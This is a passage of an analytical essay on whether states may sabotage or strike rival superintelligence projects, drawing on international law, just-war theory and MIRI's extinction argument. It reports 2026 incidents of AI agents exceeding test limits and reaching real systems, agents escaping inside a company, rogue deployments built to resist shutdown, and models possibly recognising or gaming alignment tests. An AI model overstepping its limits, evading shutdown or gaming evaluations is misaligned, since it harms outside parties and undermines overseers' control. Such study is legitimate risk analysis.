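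Most sabotage would be less conspicuous than a missile strike, but it could still count as force. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, explains that whether an act counts as force depends on its effects, not the kind of weapon used. Physical damage clearly counts. A growing number of states also count cyber operations with effects comparable to those of a conventional attack, and Buchan agrees that disabling a network or deleting data can qualify. A few governments would include serious economic harm, such as crashing a stock market, which Buchan considers too broad. Buchan also favours a threshold of seriousness based on how long the attack lasted, what it hit and how much damage it did.

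On this account, feeding a project bad data that delays it by a week would probably not be a use of force, but wiping the only copies of a model's weights might be. Planting dormant code in the project's computers is not a use of force, though it may be an unlawful threat.

A state whose sabotage stays below the threshold doesn't need to invoke Article 51, and the state developing superintelligence gains no right to respond with armed force. The sabotage can still violate that state's sovereignty and the principle of non-intervention, which forbids one state to coerce another over matters the other may decide for itself. If it does, the sabotaging state needs another legal excuse, perhaps that it was taking a countermeasure against an earlier breach of duty by its rival.

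Secrecy also undermines deterrence, because a threat works only if the other side knows about it. But threatening to wreck a state's research unless it stops is plainly an attempt to coerce, and without a treaty, a state's research policy is its own affair. The threatening state could therefore breach the rule against intervention by announcing the threat, even if the sabotage it planned would never amount to force.

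### Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad that was close to starting up. Israel claimed self-defence, arguing that Iraq still considered itself at war with Israel, that the reactor was meant for making bombs, and that attacking it once it was running would have spread radioactive material over the city. The last argument is that time to act was running out, much like the argument for striking an AI project before it is hardened against attack.

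The Security Council unanimously rejected the claim in Resolution 487, which strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. The resolution told Israel to refrain from such acts "or threats thereof", recognised Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and considered Iraq entitled to redress. The United States voted in favour and, according to Just Security, held that "the military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" is not a sufficient basis for defensive force.

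This is a poor precedent for bombing a data centre. A reactor has a much narrower range of uses than a data centre, and Iraq's leaders were openly hostile to Israel, yet the claim failed. However, Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international inspections, which the Council noted. A state developing superintelligence has no comparable inspection system to cite in its defence, but for the same reason it has made no promise that a rival could accuse it of breaking.

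Later events did not clearly vindicate the raid either. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid pushed Iraq from a slow, ambiguous effort into a larger, secret weapons programme.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear and missile programmes on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States struck the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The American report to the UN Security Council, *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i.* (2025), describes a preventive aim, to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and so stop it from getting and using a bomb. But the letter bases its legal case on collective self-defence, the right to help an ally that is under attack, and cites decades of attacks by Iran and allied militias and a conflict already under way between Iran and Israel. Iran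 replied to the UN Security Council (2025) that this was an attempt to legitimise a doctrine of pre-emptive war, and cited Resolution 487.

The two allies attacked again on 28 February 2026, in a much larger campaign. The United States called this the latest stage of the same conflict in another letter to the UN Security Council, *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), and complained that Iran had been expanding its missile production to shield a revived nuclear programme. President Trump had claimed that the June strikes "obliterated" the nuclear sites, but eight months later his government was fighting partly to stop Iran from rebuilding. This suggests that a state that uses force preventively may have to do so repeatedly.

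In April the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, set out the fullest version of the case in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He argued that the earlier conflict had never ended, and that a state in a continuing conflict need not justify each new round of fighting. He expressly did not rely on a claim that an attack was imminent.

Most international lawyers who commented were unpersuaded. In March, a former government lawyer who had helped to draft such letters answered the American letter of 10 March in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026). The lawyer argued that a ceasefire had ended the fighting in June 2025 and that Washington had not identified an armed attack by Iran that would justify a new campaign, and made much the same case against Rubinstein's statement after it appeared. The lawyer added that an existing conflict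 determines which rules of combat apply but does not settle who had a right to start shooting. Russia's armed conflict with Ukraine since 2014, for example, did not make its 2022 invasion lawful.

Governments judged the attack on Iran less harshly than lawyers did. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) reports that Canada and Australia supported the operation, while Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand declined to judge its legality. Spain and later Italy rejected it as unlawful, and China and Russia condemned it. The article offers two explanations for the difference. Some states may have thought the attack illegal but legitimate, as many did when NATO bombed Serbia over Kosovo. Others may have been reviving the nineteenth-century right of self-preservation, which put a state's survival before its legal duties. The article warns that any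 state could abuse such a right.

A right of self-preservation would strongly support the aggression argument, but the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons does little to establish one for a state that has not been attacked. Defenders of the right sometimes cite the opinion because the Court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. That uncertainty was about which weapons a state may use when it already has a right to defend itself.

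A footnote to Rubinstein's statement comes closest to the case for MAIM. In it, he argues that self-defence cannot require a state to wait until an avowed enemy has a nuclear missile ready to launch, because the last effective chance to strike would come before the enemy had the weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja could make the same argument about superintelligence. But the government kept this argument in a footnote and built its case on past attacks. It had a strong incentive to claim a right of prevention, so its reluctance suggests that it did not expect other states to accept one. Iran's foreign minister was still attacking the idea in November 2026, writing that future risks alone give no ground for self-defence, according to EconoTimes' *Iran's Araghchi Challenges U.S. Legal Case for Feb. 28 Strikes* (2026).

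Most of what the United States relied on to justify attacking Iran is missing from the AI case. The letters about Iran list embassy seizures, bombings, militia attacks and missile barrages going back to 1979. An American lawyer defending a strike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese lawyer defending the reverse, would have no such list. Other governments would not easily be as sympathetic either. *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* attributes much of their sympathy to the Iranian regime's massacre of thousands of protesters in January 2026 and to its threats against its neighbours. Few governments would see a training run as comparable. Still, a government considering sabotage will have noticed from the episode that a state can attack a rival's programme on weak legal grounds and face modest diplomatic consequences.

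### Data centres as targets

Even a state with a valid claim of self-defence may attack only lawful targets, because the law of armed conflict is separate from the rules on starting a war and binds the victim of aggression as much as the aggressor. The fighting of 2026 gave lawyers their first real cases involving data centres.

On 1 March Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike that may have been aimed at something nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented case of armed forces deliberately targeting commercial data centres. Banking and food-delivery apps stopped working, and disruption in the Emirates lasted at least eleven days. The Intercept (2026) reported that Tasnim, a quasi-official Iranian news agency, then published a list of dozens more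 sites in the region, including data centres owned by Microsoft and Google, under the heading "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". According to Lawfare, American and Israeli forces also reportedly bombed at least two data centres on 5 March.

The lawyers Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt set out the test for a lawful target in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. The object must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. The particular building has to serve military operations, or the attacker has to have firm grounds for expecting that it will. A contract between the owner and an army is not enough, nor is the fact that somebody once trained a military model there. The prevailing view is that an attacker in real doubt must treat the building as civilian.

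Iranian state television said that the strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. Buzatu explains in *Bombing Clouds* (2026) that an attacker must verify a target before striking it. Buzatu adds that cloud companies move work between sites and conceal what runs where, so outsiders can seldom know what a given building is used for. No public evidence shows that armed forces were using the Gulf sites. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Opinio Juris, 2026) concludes that the Iranian strikes were likely war crimes, whereas Klonowska and Schmitt say only that they were unlawful if the sites had no present or almost certain future military use.

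These rules create a problem for MAIM. A military programme that is training systems to plan operations would probably qualify as a target. A commercial laboratory close to an intelligence recursion might not, because its work does not yet contribute to any military operation and its future military use is speculative. The laboratory could therefore still be a civilian object when a rival most wants to attack it. If the rival waits until the system is trained and in military use, the company may already have copied the weights to other sites. The training site may by then have no military role, and attacking one of several sites that run the system would bring little military advantage to weigh against the harm to civilians.

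How much of that harm counts is disputed. The United States and Israel hold that once part of a building serves military operations, the whole building is a military objective, and the attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that an attacker must count those servers and spare them where feasible, for instance by using a cyber operation instead of a bomb. If the Chinese government adopted the American view, it would see fewer legal limits on attacking American data centres. UNIDIR notes that civilians, such as engineers inside the building, lose their protection only if they take a direct part in hostilities, and it is an open question whether keeping a dual-use data centre running counts as direct participation.

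### Growing power as a cause of war

The Charter does not settle the moral question, because a law written in 1945 may be badly suited to a danger nobody had imagined. Long before then, philosophers and jurists were debating whether a neighbour's growing power could justify war.

Alberico Gentili, an Italian jurist who taught at Oxford, gave the bolder answer in *De iure belli* (1598). He thought it foolish to wait for an attack that one could see coming, and allowed war against dangers that an enemy was preparing and even some that were merely probable. He had in mind Spain and the Ottoman Empire, which he suspected of seeking universal dominion, so his argument concerned something very like a bid for dominance. But even Gentili did not think that power alone justified war. If a prince grew strong by inheritance or election, his neighbours needed some further reason to fear him before they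 attacked.

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius rejected the whole approach in *De jure belli ac pacis* (1625), finding it contrary to all justice that the mere possibility of being attacked should give a right to attack. He argued that human beings never enjoy complete security, and that a defensive war requires moral certainty about a neighbour's intentions as well as its power. His example of a neighbour building a fortress on its own land fits the present case well. If no agreement forbids the fortress, the proper response is to build fortifications of one's own. For a nuclear power worried about superintelligence, that would mean the countermeasures Fearon describes, such as more decoys.

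Emer de Vattel took a middle position in *The Law of Nations* (1758). He held that a state's growth alone gives its neighbours no right to attack. But if a state that has already shown itself unjust, grasping or domineering is about to gain a formidable increase in power, its neighbours may ask it for guarantees and may use force if it refuses. Applied to AI, this rule would require a state to propose inspections or agreed limits before threatening a rival's project, and would treat the rival's refusal of fair terms as the decisive evidence. This is more demanding than the aggression argument and more practical than seeking moral certainty. The rule's weakness is that it depends on judging a state's character, and rivals can describe any great power's record as grasping.

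The American philosopher Michael Walzer criticised this tradition in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Its defenders had argued that the balance of power protects everyone's liberty and that fighting early, before the balance tips, is less damaging than fighting late. Walzer replied that if states generally acted on this reasoning, every shift in power would bring a war. But he also thought the *Caroline* formula too strict, and proposed that a state may strike first when it faces a sufficient threat. Such a threat has three parts: a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that turns the intent into a real danger, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk.

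Walzer's model case was Israel's first strike in 1967, after Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, moved its army into Sinai and spoken of destroying Israel. In Walzer's view, boastful speeches by politicians do not show an intent to injure, and building up weapons in an ordinary arms race is not active preparation unless it breaks a limit that the parties have agreed on, formally or tacitly.

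### Walzer's test applied to two projects

A commercial laboratory that is close to automating its research fails the condition of intent, since its executives' ambitious talk about the future does not express a wish to harm another country. It also fails the condition of preparation. Walzer excludes a state buying missiles in an arms race, and a company buying chips is further from an attack than that. The laboratory may satisfy the condition about waiting, because a rival that delays could lose the chance of limited sabotage. But waiting adds danger only if an attack is coming. A government that used only this condition would be relying, like Gentili, on merely probable dangers, but without the further reason for fear that even he required.

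The accusation is much stronger against a state that openly runs a crash programme for an AI monopoly. Walzer is concerned with threats to a state's political independence as well as its territory, so a government that declares that it aims to dictate terms to other states has shown an intent to injure, even if it believes its rule would be good for them. Promising only to "win the AI race" does not show that intent, because it may be the boasting that Walzer discounts.

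Preparation is harder to establish. Military command of the project, trials of AI cyberweapons against foreign command networks, or sabotage of other countries' laboratories would all be evidence of it. The project's size alone would not be, because a crash programme without an agreed limit is an arms race. If the state had agreed to stay out of intelligence recursion and its programme then broke that limit, the training runs would count as preparation under Walzer's test. They would also fall under the exception in the *Nicaragua* judgment for limits that a state has accepted. A threatening state that wants to substantiate its accusation therefore has a strong reason to seek an agreed limit before it issues threats.

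Whether waiting greatly increases the risk depends on which country is waiting. One with a large, well-hidden nuclear force can strengthen that force, as Grotius would have advised, whereas one with a few vulnerable warheads has less time. The declared monopoly programme could therefore satisfy all three conditions, but only if it clearly aimed to dominate, its conduct went beyond building, and its rival had run out of safer defences.

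Walzer designed the test for war, and a state might object that corrupting a training run is much less than war. In a preface to the 2006 edition, Walzer argues that measures short of war, such as enforcing a no-fly zone, need more permissive rules. This argument helps justify the mildest sabotage but helps less as the threat escalates, because a government that threatens a small act of sabotage and intends to strike if the sabotage fails must justify the strike too.

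David Luban, an American philosopher and legal scholar, raised a different objection in *Preventive War* (2004) by asking what would happen if every state followed the rule that one state claims for itself. A general licence to attack developing dangers would make war far more common, because governments judge such dangers badly and in their own favour. It would also make rivals legitimate targets for each other, since each would have reason to fear a preventive attack from the other. This closely matches the position of two states racing toward superintelligence. Luban allows an exception for rogue states with a violent ideology, a record of aggression and a growing capacity to do great harm. Washington and Beijing could each accuse the other of meeting this description, but the exception depends on how a state has behaved, and owning the best AI system would not be enough to make a state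 an exception.

A defender of the aggression argument might accept some mistaken attacks under the rule on the grounds that permanent subjection to another state is worse than a few wrecked data centres. Whether that justifies the rule depends on how many mistakes there would be and what each would risk. Suppose states following the rule attacked ten projects run by nuclear powers, only one project was really a bid for dominance, and each attack carried a 5% chance of nuclear war. The nine mistaken attacks alone would bring a 37% chance of at least one nuclear war.

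## Setting out the claim of shared hazard

A commercial laboratory that wishes nobody any harm has a good answer to the charge of aggression. The same answer does nothing to meet the complaint that the laboratory may lose control of what it builds. The hazard argument starts from that complaint:

1. A project that begins an intelligence recursion may produce AI systems that nobody controls.
2. Such a system could do catastrophic damage, and the damage would not stop at the developing state's borders.
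3. The developing state would suffer along with everyone else.
4. People in other countries never agreed to run this risk, and could not protect themselves once control was lost.
5. Other states may therefore insist that the project stop, whatever its owner intends.

The word "insist" can mean anything from sending a diplomatic note to launching an air raid. Someone can agree that other states are entitled to object to a dangerous project without agreeing that they are entitled to bomb it.

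### Danger without an enemy

These steps do not depend on what the developing state wants. A laboratory that lets a contagious virus escape harms its neighbours whether it was working on a vaccine or a weapon. The accuser therefore does not have to work out a rival's aims from its capabilities, which is the hardest task in the aggression argument. It must instead judge how likely a complicated system is to escape, and its own scientists may disagree about that.

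The argument also doesn't depend on anyone gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The project that loses control could be in fifth place, or in a country that nobody considers a rival. Fearon's defence of nuclear deterrence is also much less relevant here. Hidden submarines deter a government because it has cities to lose, but an AI system with copies running in data centres across a dozen countries has no comparable target. Mazarr's point about bottlenecks still holds, because an uncontrolled system, like a government, would need laboratories, factories or human helpers to do great harm.

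The developing state's own exposure to the hazard gives it a reason to stop voluntarily, so a rival can hope to persuade it. But that exposure also lets the developing state reply that it has as much to lose as anyone and has judged the risk worth taking. This reply is weak because the gains are less widely shared than the losses. Suppose a recursion has a 90% chance of success, worth 50 to the developing state and nothing to its neighbours, and a 10% chance of a disaster that means a loss of 100 for every country. On average, the developing state would gain 35 and each neighbour would lose 10. The neighbours might gain on average if success also brought them new medicines, but they would still have had no say in whether to take the risk.

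### The case for enforcing a ban

The best-known early statement of the argument is an article that Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published in TIME in March 2023. It appeared shortly after an open letter calling for AI laboratories to pause for six months, which Yudkowsky thought far too short. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and a limit on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved. He argued that if a country outside the agreement was assembling a large cluster of AI chips, other states should fear a breach of the ban more than a war, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought nuclear powers should even accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

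Yudkowsky's ban would bind the states that enforced it. He wrote that China needed to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage, and that nobody should present the matter as a conflict between national interests.

Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war also depends on his belief that continuing AI development would kill everyone. Someone who accepts each step of his argument but puts the chance of extinction at 2% could reasonably consider an airstrike on a nuclear power more dangerous than the data centre.

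In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "anyone" in the title means that the outcome does not depend on who builds superintelligence or why. Yudkowsky and Soares want states that enforce a ban to explain that they are acting out of fear for everyone's survival, including their own people's. MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence gives the same reason for enforcing its limits.

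MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) sets out the reasoning behind "everyone dies". MIRI argues that AI progress will not level off at human ability. Its example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that in three days went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to outplaying any human. A superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, because succeeding at long and difficult tasks requires persisting past obstacles. Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones, because developers can reward good behaviour in training but cannot directly set the system's goals or check which ones it has acquired. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, because people might try to switch it off and because they use resources it could put to other purposes. MIRI therefore expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods.

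The step about wrong goals is the easiest to dispute. A system's goals might be imperfect without being deadly. The claim is also limited to present methods, so a developer could argue that its own methods are better, though it would have to explain what had changed.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda also from MIRI, call loss of control the default outcome of superintelligence built in the near term. They propose that states jointly build the means to halt AI development, and then halt it until researchers have justified confidence that they can resume safely, which might take decades. They rate the risk of losing control as medium and the risk of war as high in a world like the one in MAIM, and both as low under a coordinated halt. These ratings are only their judgement, but they show that some of the people most convinced of the hazard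 consider threats by individual states a poor remedy for it.

Barnett and Scher also point out that mutual sabotage requires each project to be secure enough to keep its technology from terrorists, yet open enough for foreign spies to watch and damage it. Anyone who relies on the hazard argument should count this as a drawback, because a poorly guarded system is more likely to reach somebody who would release it.

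### Compton's threshold

Hendrycks and colleagues begin with recursion. They imagine one AI that does world-class research at about 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. They expect people to lose control of such a process for two reasons. First, controlling the whole process depends on controlling the first generation of systems, and today's safeguards are only partly reliable. Second, engineers usually learn by testing things and fixing what breaks, but nobody can run large-scale tests of a recursion's later stages without risking disaster. They conclude that if people start a "full-throttle" recursion, losing control is "highly likely and the default".

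This claim is narrower than MIRI's because it concerns only recursion at full speed with existing safeguards. It might not apply to a slow recursion in which people examined each generation before letting it build another, and Hendrycks and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that extensive monitoring can reduce the risk. They do not give a probability for "highly likely."

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest how much risk would be tolerable. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In their account, J. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what level of risk was acceptable, and Compton answered three in a million. Calculations suggested that the real risk was lower, so the test went ahead.

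Compton's threshold, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, is less cautious than it sounds, because with about eight billion people alive it amounts to 24,000 deaths on average. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as large. The paper warns that governments might still accept a double-digit risk if the alternative was to fall behind a rival, much as some people said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War. If three competing states each ran a recursion with an independent 10% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 27%.

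Compton's threshold is more useful as a reminder of how careful people have been than as a practical test for AI. Physicists could estimate the risk of ignition from what they knew about nuclear reactions. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI systems escape control, so a developer could not show that the risk from its recursion was below three in a million even if it was. The scientists also set the threshold to decide when they themselves should hold back, so it is not a standard for when a foreign government may stop somebody else.

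### What the stated probabilities measure

People often cite experts' estimates instead of a theory. MIRI quotes two by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In one, Hinton said he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. In the other, from April 2024, he put "the existential threat" at more than 50%. These are estimates of different things, since the lower figure is for human extinction within 20 years, while the higher one has no date and a vaguer outcome.

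Neither figure is a measured frequency, because superintelligence has no track record to measure. Hinton's estimate is an expert's judgement, which is a good reason not to dismiss the danger. But it covers every AI project over many years, whereas a threat of sabotage is directed at one. If his 10% came from fifty equally dangerous projects, each would carry a risk of about 0.2%. That is still about 700 times Compton's threshold, but a cabinet deciding whether to attack a nuclear power might react very differently to 0.2% than to 10%. The risk would probably be concentrated in a few projects, so identifying them is all the more important.

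### Evidence from 2026

Some of the evidence concerns how close developers are to a recursion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is not yet a recursion, since people still direct the work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a foreign government would presumably have less evidence than METR did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible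 that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Other evidence concerns whether developers can trust the systems they already have. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk that misaligned models, which have aims their developers did not intend, will cause a catastrophe. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company now rates this risk as low, up from very low in February. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that it would very probably have noticed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from most other kinds of misalignment. It admits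 that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they grow.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's verdict in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

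Their reason for agreeing matters more to the hazard argument than the rating does. If models are safe because they cannot yet do enough damage, they will stop being safe once they are capable of it, and recursive self-improvement is meant to make them more capable as fast as possible.

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted on outside systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's first search missed one case from January, which it found only in August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment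 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a separate test, in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

A larger episode took place at OpenAI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), which Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien wrote for the book's anniversary, describes agents that broke loose inside the company in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. According to this account, the public learned in August that the episode was much worse than OpenAI's first announcements had implied. The three writers are campaigning for a ban, but OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and was one of those affected, have also published accounts.

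The incidents are better evidence that harm can spread beyond the developer than that people can lose control of AI. An American company's model, while a British government body was testing it, affected people who had no part in the test. People never fully lost control, because they could still shut the agents down, and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic.

People disagree about what the incidents show about the models' aims. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that one critic faults the company for a letter telling Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a claim Anthropic later retreated from. To an outsider whose systems an agent has broken into, the developer failed to contain it whether the cause was a misconfiguration or the model's goals. But the cause matters for predicting future incidents, since a company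 can correct a network setting much more easily than a model's goals.

The incidents occurred in nine of the 43 British runs, or 21%, and there were four cases in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. The British runs were all hacking exercises with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off, whereas Anthropic's first scan flagged fewer than 2% of the transcripts for signs of internet access. Both rates are easy to misuse, and neither measures how often a recursion would escape.

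### How far the sceptics are right

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss of control "nascent". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. Cotra, who works with METR, thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even over a few months, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve their successors will suddenly produce something able to overpower states. This uncertainty is a reason for a developer to slow down, and also for a foreign government to hesitate before attacking, since the government cannot measure the danger either.

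A sceptic can cite Skorburg (2026), who argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that AI agents are far more capable than they are reliable, and that this gap protects people from an AI takeover for now. Fearon makes a similar point about a disarming nuclear strike, which has many steps and can fail at any of them. Skorburg's view fits the findings of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from earlier in the year, which examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start small ones, but could not make them highly robust against attempts to shut them down.

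The reassurance may not last. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and the trouble at OpenAI began about two months after the period METR had assessed. Skorburg also expects the reliability gap to close, though he worries more about how people will reorganise work around AI than about a rebellion.

Other people expect control to keep pace with capability. Dario Amodei, in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, defends Anthropic's strategy of staying at the frontier and showing rivals how to build the technology responsibly. Companies do respond to warnings. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both say they slowed part of their training to improve safety after the year's incidents. If safety research speeds up along with everything else, a recursion might remain under supervision. But the companies slowed down after incidents they had failed to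 prevent, and in a fast recursion they might not have a chance to correct such a failure.

The evidence in late 2026 makes it reasonable to fear that fast recursive self-improvement would produce AI that present methods can't control, but it does not support MIRI's near-certainty that the result would be extinction, or any particular probability of extinction.

### From "everyone" to one project

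A state that threatens a particular data centre needs a claim about the danger from that data centre, not just the general claim that superintelligence endangers everyone. The state should be able to describe what kind of system the project might produce, why the staff might fail to contain it, how it could get out, what it could do abroad, and why defences there would not stop it.

Hendrycks and colleagues sketch one such path, in which an uncontrolled system copies itself to other data centres, steals money to pay for its plans, takes over robots and uses them to spread biological weapons. They offer this as a simplified baseline, but it is specific enough to argue with. A critic can reply that robots are still too few and too clumsy, and that governments can harden data centres and watch for disease. If those replies succeed, the threatening state has to describe another path.

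Some kinds of loss of control cannot be traced to a single project. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that companies and armies will keep handing decisions to AI because their competitors do, until people can no longer take them back. That may be a grave danger, but destroying a data centre would hardly reduce it. They also worry that one person might deliberately release a powerful agent, which is mainly a reason to demand better security. An intelligence recursion is different because it happens in an identifiable project that somebody could stop.

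Suppose a country outside any agreement builds a large cluster of AI chips to forecast the weather and run customer-service chatbots. Under Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal, the cluster's existence could be enough to justify attacking it. States that join a ban can sensibly accept this crude limit because it is easy to check and they all give something up for it. This country accepted no limit, and the prediction that superintelligence would kill everyone does not show that its weather forecasts threaten anybody. The accusation of endangering others would be much stronger against a project that was running a recursion on machines with internet access, had already let agents out, and refused to let anyone inspect its safeguards.

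Even then, the threatening state has to consider what would happen after it stopped the project. If six laboratories in three countries are about equally close to a recursion, disabling one leaves most of the danger in place and may make the others hurry. If the threatening state runs one of the other five, it could have reduced everyone's risk by stopping its own project.

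## Testing the claim of shared hazard in law and ethics

International law helps the hazard argument more than the aggression argument, at least at first. Governments have argued for about a century over smoke, sewage and radiation that cross borders, and they accept that a state must take care that activities on its territory don't do serious harm abroad. They agree much less about what a neighbour may do when a state takes too little care.

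### The smelter at Trail

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the border, drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State and damaged crops and timber. Canada and the United States agreed in 1935 to arbitrate. Canada paid $350,000 for damage before 1932, and the tribunal awarded another $78,000 in 1938 for the years since, according to the environmental law portal InforMEA.

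In its final award of 1941, published in the United Nations' series of arbitral awards as *Trail smelter case* (UNRIAA, 1952), the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that injures another country by fumes. The rule applies only if the case is serious and the complaining state proves the injury by "clear and convincing evidence".

The Trail Smelter award made Canada answerable for a private company, so a state could not easily disown an AI laboratory on its soil. The award offers less support to a foreign government that wants to stop the laboratory. The tribunal was dealing with damage that had already happened, and it had authority only because Canada had agreed to arbitrate. The tribunal also let the smelter keep operating, with gas recorders and controls on emissions.

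The tribunal drew on older disputes between the parts of federal states, two of which fit AI rather well. Missouri once asked the US Supreme Court to stop Illinois from polluting a tributary of the Mississippi. The Court refused, partly because Missouri was doing the same thing. A state that ran its own intelligence recursion while complaining of a rival's could expect a similar answer. The Swiss canton of Solothurn sued its neighbour Aargau over a shooting range that endangered Solothurn's territory. The Swiss court first banned the shooting but later let it resume with better safety works, saying that Solothurn went too far in demanding an end to all danger. Someone worried about superintelligence could reply that Aargau could improve its range after an accident, but human extinction would leave no one to correct the mistake. That is a good reason to require much stricter precautions, but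 neighbours have never had a legal right to be free of all risk.

### Assessment, notice and consultation

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, turned the duty of care into a procedure in its *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Centre for International Law, 2001). Under the articles, a state must make any hazardous activity subject to its permission and assess the danger to other countries before granting it. If the danger is significant, the state must notify the countries at risk, share its technical information and wait up to six months for a reply. Any of the states concerned can then call for consultations. A country that has not been notified but has reasonable grounds for concern can explain them in writing and ask for the same treatment. During consultations, it can also ask for the activity to be suspended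 for a reasonable period, where appropriate.

An intelligence recursion seems to be the kind of activity that the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) were meant to cover. They define risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm. Under the commentary, a risk counts if a properly informed observer would have seen it, even if the people running the activity underestimated it. The required care increases with the danger. A government need not run private businesses, but it has to regulate them. Switzerland accepted responsibility on this basis in 1986, after an accident at the chemical company Sandoz polluted the Rhine. A government that let a company begin a recursion without assessing the danger to foreigners would fall short of the same standard, even if nothing went wrong.

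But the Commission gave the countries at risk no veto. If consultations fail, the state planning the activity may go ahead, provided it takes their interests into account. It may also withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security, which could cover most of what a rival would want to know about an AI project. Disputes can go to an impartial fact-finding commission, but only if the parties haven't agreed on another method within six months. This timetable suits a chemical plant, but an AI's recursive self-improvement could be over before the fact-finding commission is set up.

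The articles also cover only harm that follows from an activity's physical consequences, a limit meant to exclude things like monetary policy. An escaped AI that shut down foreign hospitals would cause physical harm, but lawyers for the state developing it could argue that the harm came from software and not from the data centre's physical qualities. The Commission's example of a weapons stockpile separates the two justifications for sabotage. The articles cover the danger that the stockpile will blow up by accident, but not the fear that its owner will use the weapons in a war.

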